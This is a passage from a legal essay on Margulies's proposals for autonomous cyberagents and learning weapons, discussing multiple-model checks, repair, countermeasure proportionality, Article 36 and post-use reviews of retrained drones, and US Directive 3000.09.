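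How much a second model helps depends on what the agent does when the two disagree. Suppose the trick fools each model half the time, each model mistakes 2 percent of civilian networks for government ones, and the models err independently. If the agent responds only when both models identify a government network, it will wrongly attack 0.04 percent of civilian networks. But Pacifica needs to fool only one model to hide, so it will succeed 75 percent of the time. If one model's identification is enough, Pacifica will hide only 25 percent of the time, but the agent will wrongly attack about 4 percent of civilian networks. Either rule helps with one aim, protecting civilians or exposing Pacifica, but makes the other harder.

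Even these invented figures depend on the models making unrelated mistakes. Computer scientists have found that an input designed to fool one neural network often fools others, especially if developers trained them on similar data. Margulies rightly asks for disparate methods, but a military would have to test whether its methods fail on different cases, since two suppliers may have bought the same data.

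Margulies answers the objection that coordination takes time by citing the speed of software and Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling. Faster chips would reduce the delay, but they would not make the models' errors less similar.

Repair applies when a cyberagent damages civilian networks or those of another country. The responsible state would, where feasible, supply a patch that restores the affected software. In the 2021 version of the argument, in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, Margulies adds that the state should have its repair plan ready before it attacks. He would then count less expected harm in the proportionality assessment, but would not discount harm that a patch cannot undo. His example of such harm is an investor who misses the chance to sell a falling stock. A graver example would be a patient who dies while a hospital's computers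 are down.

The recipient must also be willing to install the patch. A hospital disabled by Arcadia's malware has little reason to trust more software from Arcadia. Margulies suggests that an international organisation could act as an intermediary between hostile states, much as the Red Cross does with aid. He concedes that repair is the least practicable of his proposals and departs furthest from existing law, and he offers a version without it. It is also the hardest to apply to physical weapons, because a patch cannot repair physical damage to a building such as the bakery.

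### Leeway outside armed conflict

Margulies says that taking these steps, together with review, would satisfy the rule of precautions in armed conflict. This is too strong as a general claim, because Article 57 requires all feasible precautions. A state could map a network, use three models and prepare a patch, but still break the rule by disabling a port's computers at noon when midnight would have worked just as well and put fewer civilians at risk.

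The steps would not excuse disproportionate harm in armed conflict either. Margulies offers a state that takes them a "margin of appreciation" only in self-defence and countermeasures. This margin is a measure of deference about how strong a response is proportionate. He takes the term from the European Court of Human Rights and bases its use for countermeasures largely on the 1978 *Air Service* arbitration between the United States and France.

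France had refused to let an American airline switch to a smaller plane in London on a route from San Francisco to Paris. In response, the US government threatened to close Air France's route between Paris and Los Angeles. The tribunal ruled that the threat was not "clearly disproportionate", although it covered more flights than the French restriction. It observed that proportionality can at best be judged by approximation.

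Margulies infers that a victim state's response may somewhat exceed the original wrong. If it had to match the wrong exactly, he argues, the state would be too cautious and respond too weakly to change the other state's behaviour. The result in *Air Service* supports some flexibility, but the word "approximation" is weaker evidence because it could simply describe how hard the tribunal's own task was. Margulies also limits this flexibility. He thinks the United States could not have answered a dispute over plane sizes by disrupting French police or financial networks, because those interests are much more important.

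His claim that states must take precautions in countermeasures at all is more controversial. He cites in support the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which advises that even cyber operations below the level of force should not cause civilians unnecessary inconvenience. Gary Brown, a specialist in the law of cyber operations, objected that this is American policy and that the manual should have made that clear. Michael Schmitt, general editor of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, also reads the passage as policy.

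Margulies answers that the department stated the duty without qualification and that his own analysis further supports it. He adds that the Tallinn experts call for "considerable care" in countermeasures, including mapping the target system. This does not fully answer the objection, because a government can follow a practice without believing that the law requires it, and customary law depends on that belief. His analysis cannot show that the department held it. He also acknowledges that the Tallinn passage may concern only how a state proves that its response was proportionate.

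That narrower reading gives Margulies a fallback, because he thinks precautions already count as evidence under existing law, even though he describes the full duty to take them outside armed conflict as law that should develop. If Arcadia's countermeasure shuts down a clinic in Ruritania, records showing that Arcadia mapped the network beforehand would help it argue that it had acted with care, though they would help less if the map had shown the clinic.

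## Reviewing weapons that learn, before and after use

Margulies's remaining precaution for cyberagents is review, by which he mainly means studying how an agent performed after a state has used it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires a different kind of review, in which a state examines the legality of a new weapon before its forces use it.

### What Article 36 requires

The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, and they owe this duty in peacetime too. A state that buys a drone abroad must review it even if the seller already has. States don't have to publish the results, so outsiders can rarely tell how careful a review was.

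Margulies thinks the threshold for passing an Article 36 review is low. In his account, the state must find that the weapon is not inherently indiscriminate, and a weapon passes if the state could use it lawfully in some context, such as against an enemy force. He is right that Article 36 does not rule out every weapon that someone could misuse, since rifles are lawful even though a soldier can murder a civilian with one.

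But under the words "in some or all circumstances", reviewers need more than one example of lawful use. Suppose an army wants an armed drone that finds and attacks mobile rocket launchers but often mistakes farm trucks for them. The army could use it lawfully over empty desert, so on Margulies's reading it passes. If the army plans to fly it over farm roads, reviewers who considered only the desert would have ignored the circumstances that matter most. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. Such a review might approve the drone for the desert and forbid its use near farms.

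Margulies considers Article 36 vital where it applies, but points out that a cyber tool may not be a "weapon" in the article's sense. The Stuxnet malware is relatively easy to classify as one, because it made centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant overheat and Iran had to replace them. Liivoja and Väljataga describe it as arguably the first highly autonomous weapon, depending on how one defines a weapon. A program that only copied the plant's files would be harder to classify, though its owner could add destructive code later. Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland address this question of definition in a chapter on reviewing autonomous cyber capabilities in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume.

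Margulies adds that Article 36 does not apply to countermeasures or other actions outside armed conflict. But if a state develops malware that it could also use as a weapon in war, it has to review the malware even if it first uses it in a peacetime dispute.

### When retraining makes a new weapon

Suppose the army improves its drone until, in trials, it mistakes only 10 out of 1,000 civilian trucks for launchers. The lawyers approve it for use over country roads. Once war begins, the enemy hides its launchers under tarpaulins, and the drone misses most of them. Engineers retrain the model on video from the front but leave the drone's airframe, warhead and orders unchanged. The drone now finds the covered launchers, but farmers cover their loads too, and it mistakes 80 out of 1,000 covered farm trucks for launchers.

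The engineers might miss the problem if they repeated the original trial. None of the 1,000 trucks in that trial had a cover, so the retrained drone could still make only 10 mistakes and appear as safe as the version the lawyers approved.

When engineers retrain a weapon, the army at least has an occasion to check the new version before releasing it. It would have no such occasion with a drone that adjusted its own model after every mission. After a month, each drone in a fleet of 200 could be a slightly different weapon.

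Mistakes can also become more common even if the software doesn't change. Suppose the retrained drone still mistakes 1 percent of uncovered trucks for launchers, and 8 percent of covered ones. In spring, when 10 of every 1,000 trucks have covers, it would make about 11 mistakes per 1,000 trucks. At harvest time, when 500 of every 1,000 have covers, it would make 45.

Article 36 does not define "new". If every change produced a new weapon, the army would need a legal review for each small fix to the navigation software, perhaps several a week in a war where both sides keep adapting, but if no change did, it could keep relying on the approval of a model it had replaced. Under the Red Cross guide, new weapons include those that a state modifies after an earlier review, which supports reviewing the retrained drone again. But the guide is not binding, and how much a model must change to count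 as new is open to argument.

A sensible test for when a change calls for a new review is whether it affects something the earlier legal conclusion depended on. If lawyers approved a drone because it rarely mistook civilian trucks for launchers, they should review it again after a change in how it recognises launchers, but not after a battery upgrade.

Nobody knows what retraining has done to a model until someone tests it. The army needs to test every retrained model before deciding whether the new version also needs a legal review, and the tests must include civilian objects that resemble whatever the engineers have just taught the model to find. For a drone that learns in the field, the army could freeze the model at intervals and test it. It could also set limits in advance on how far the drone's behaviour may change, but it would still need regular tests to know whether the drone had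 exceeded them.

In the 2020 article, Margulies relies on continuing review, which he derives from the duty of constant care. He does not argue there that learning triggers a new Article 36 review.

### Margulies's review after use

Margulies's proposal concerns cyberagents, though much of it could apply to the drone. In his example, Arcadia's malware responds to an intrusion by Pacifica but hits civilian networks, clearly violating international law. Arcadia would have to find out why this happened, and the malware's designers would have to act on the findings.

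Margulies treats review as already part of the duty of constant care in armed conflict. This is a reasonable inference, though Article 57(1) does not mention reviews. If an army knows its drone hit a covered farm truck last week and sends the drone back over the same road without finding out why, it would struggle to show that it was taking constant care to spare civilians.

What should trigger a review is less clear. Margulies says that planners must regularly review how agents perform in the field, but also that an incident requires investigation only if it involves at least a plausible violation of international law. The second standard would miss useful warnings. If the drone locks on to a school bus and the supervising officer cancels the strike, nobody has broken the law, but the army has learned something important about its model. An army that investigated only suspected violations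 would not investigate this kind of error until an officer failed to stop the strike.

Margulies wants a review to cover the whole system as well as the particular incident. With a technology as new as autonomous cyberagents, he thinks reviewers may have to ask whether the state should be using it at all, depending on how serious the results were. Investigators of a soldier's war crime, by contrast, have no duty to ask whether the army should stop using human soldiers. A broader review also matters because systems can share faults in a way that soldiers don't share one soldier's bad judgment. If 200 drones run the same model, a fault in the model affects all of them.

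Margulies also wants reviewers to be more independent than existing law requires. By his account, the customary law of armed conflict requires only that command influence not skew an investigation into an alleged war crime, while international human rights law has been moving towards reviewers from outside the chain of command. Margulies would require such reviewers for cyberagents used in armed conflict, self-defence and countermeasures. Michael Schmitt, on whose study of investigations he relies, would let the complexity of each case determine how an investigation is organised. Margulies would decide in advance that cyberagents are complex enough to need the extra independence, at least until states have shown that the technology works and have resolved its systemic problems.

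Existing law requires an investigation to be effective, and Margulies argues that this may mean bringing in civilian developers and engineers, because officers may not understand the software well enough to see what went wrong. This could conflict with his demand that investigations be independent. The people who know the drone's model best are probably those who built it, and their company has a reason to blame the officer, the weather or the enemy. The army could give the main role to engineers from a government laboratory or another firm and require the manufacturer to answer their questions. These engineers would need classified video and the manufacturer's code, which neither the army nor the company will be eager to provide.

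Margulies gives states an incentive to review these weapons carefully, since a record of doing so would be persuasive evidence that they had complied with the law. But the record could also be used against them. If an army's own engineers report that a drone confuses farm trucks with launchers, and commanders keep using it unchanged, the report would help prove that the commanders knew of the danger. A state worried about this might prefer not to review its weapons, so the duty to review has to apply even when the results are likely to be unfavorable.

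### Finding out why the machine made a mistake

A review helps little if nobody can tell what caused the error. Because it is hard to put into words how a neural network reaches its outputs, Margulies suggests that reviewers define explanation more broadly. Besides changing one input at a time, they could build a decision tree that matches the network's outputs, then prune the branches that make little difference. If they found that the network had given one factor too much weight, the designers would retrain it on data that reduced that factor's role.

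To investigate a mistaken strike on a farm truck, engineers could edit the drone's last images. If the model no longer identifies a launcher once they remove the tarpaulin, the tarpaulin contributed to the mistake. An advantage of this method is that it tests the same network that made the decision. But the model might also change its answer if the engineers lighten the road or remove a second truck from the background, and each of these findings would be true without being a complete explanation. An edited image may also look unlike anything in the training data, in which case the model's response may reveal little about how it treats real trucks.

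The decision tree has a more serious weakness, because it is a different model from the one that made the mistake. Suppose a network classifies 10,000 vehicles and gets 100 wrong. Engineers build a tree that matches the network's answers on 9,900 vehicles, and they accurately report a 99 percent match. The 100 vehicles on which the two disagree could be exactly the 100 the network got wrong, in which case the tree would explain none of the mistakes the reviewers were investigating.

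Reviewers should therefore check how well the tree matches the network on the errors and on similar cases. Even when the two match, the tree can reach the same wrong answer for a different reason. It is safer to use the tree to suggest possible causes, such as the tarpaulin, and then test each one on the original network.

Some newer AI systems can explain their answers in fluent prose, but that prose is also model output and may not describe what produced the decision, so it may not solve Margulies's problem. If a system reports that it identified a launcher by the vehicle's shape, engineers can test the explanation by changing the shape and seeing whether the answer changes.

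To use any of these methods, the engineers need the images the drone received and the exact version of the model it was using. A drone that destroys itself in the attack also destroys its computer, so the army must receive the images beforehand, which jamming may prevent. If the drone learns in the field, its computer may hold the only copy of the version that made the mistake.

Retraining, the last step in Margulies's review, raises the question of Article 36 review again. The engineers add thousands of pictures of covered farm trucks, and the corrected drone again differs from the one the lawyers approved. It may have stopped attacking farmers but started attacking covered army ambulances. Margulies requires designers to act on a review's findings, but he does not explain who must check that the corrected system is legal before a state uses it again.

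A state could fill this gap by repeating the legal review throughout the weapon's life. Lawyers would then see test results for the retrained drone before it flew, whereas the kind of investigation Margulies describes might begin only after the drone had killed a farmer. His proposal would still be needed, because some mistakes will appear only in use. Repeated review would require enough lawyers and engineers to keep up with the changes, and an army under pressure might treat each review as a formality.

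### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The United States is not bound by Article 36, but its policy deals more directly with changed weapons than Margulies does. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires legal reviews when the armed services intend to acquire or modify an autonomous weapon. Three senior officials must also approve many of these weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

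A weapon that already has this approval needs it again if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, or if the enemy is expected to respond to it in substantially different ways. The retrained drone might meet this condition because of its new model or the enemy's tarpaulins. But the change must also take the drone outside the scope of the earlier approval, which depends on how the officials worded it. The retrained version arguably still fits an approval for a drone "for attacking rocket launchers on country roads", but it does not fit an approval for one that mistakes no more than 1 percent of civilian trucks for launchers.

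The department must keep testing a weapon after fielding it, to check that further changes have not weakened critical safety features and to look for new ways the system may behave. It must also monitor changes in the data the weapon receives and in its operating environment. This monitoring should catch the harvest problem, where the drone becomes more dangerous although nobody has altered it.

The directive has no separate rule for a weapon that keeps learning in use. Its provision on legal review refers to an "intended" modification, which fits an update planned by engineers better than a change a drone makes to its own model overnight. The general rules on testing and monitoring would still apply, but officials would have to decide how often to test and when the accumulated changes had become substantial.

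The reviewers are also less independent than Margulies would like. The senior officials work in the department. The working group that supports them may include civilian engineers, but all its members are federal employees or serving members of the military. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the services must still have lawyers review the weapon separately.

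None of this applies to the cyberagents for which Margulies designed his proposal, because the directive excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities. According to Liivoja and Väljataga, the directive's original drafters left them out because they were short of time and did not want to complicate an already difficult subject. The 2023 version kept the exclusion.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadline. The yearly review covers the directive, so it would not by itself require anyone to re-examine a particular weapon.

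The memorandum calls for both faster adoption of AI and rigorous testing. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how he would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or restricted human judgment over the use of force. Shorter testing would be especially risky for weapons that learn, because testing is how the department would find out that a retrained weapon had become substantially different.

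The update could also change which systems count as weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drones and munitions that strike them. Retraining the model that recognises launchers could endanger the same farmers whether the model runs on the drone or at a command centre. Even this broader definition would leave out software that only recommends targets to an officer, and the directive exempts weapons from senior review if an operator always selects the targets. An army could therefore retrain the recommending software without new senior approval, even if the officer spent only a few seconds on each recommendation.
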